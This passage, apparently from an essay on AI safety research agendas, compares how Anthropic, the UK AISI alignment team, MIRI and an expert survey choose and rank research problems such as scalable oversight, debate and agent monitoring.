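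Anthropic's January 2025 recommendations for technical safety research follow a similar rule but say little about dates. The topics include better ways to measure what models can do and whether they are aligned, how models reason internally, scalable oversight, and robustness to deliberate attack. Scalable oversight is almost unchanged from the 2016 list. The recommendations omit decision theory and logical uncertainty. Anthropic wrote them partly for researchers outside the company, so they also continue the attempt to recruit people by offering problems they can start on.

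In its 2025 agenda, AISI's alignment team proposed starting instead with a sketch of the complete argument that a developer would need to make to show that a system is safe. The gaps in the sketch become the research problems. For debate, one such gap is whether an honest debater can always win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. The team expected to restate many of these gaps as well-defined problems in established fields such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. It would then fund specialists in those fields who had never worked on alignment.

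This approach combines parts of both older rules. Like MIRI, the team starts from what people would have to know to justify confidence in an advanced system, and is willing to look for the answer in theorems. Like the concrete problems team, it wants problems that existing researchers can recognise and begin at once. Unlike MIRI, it prefers crowded subjects, because a large field with established methods can work on many gaps in parallel, which saves time. The risk is that a complexity theorist may solve the restated problem but leave the original gap open, for much the same reason that a valid proof can miss the falling vase.

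One survey suggests that specialists mostly prefer to start with what they can measure. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. Areas with high combined scores included how new abilities emerge as models grow, tests for deception, and the monitoring of AI agents, all of which researchers can work on with existing models.

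Combining the two ratings favours problems with known methods, which is right if time is short. But a tractability rating depends on the tools researchers have, and these specialists answered more than a year before OpenAI released its model's proofs. Although their importance ratings may still hold, their tractability ratings are probably out of date for any area where the main obstacle was proving things, and less so where nobody has yet worked out what to prove.
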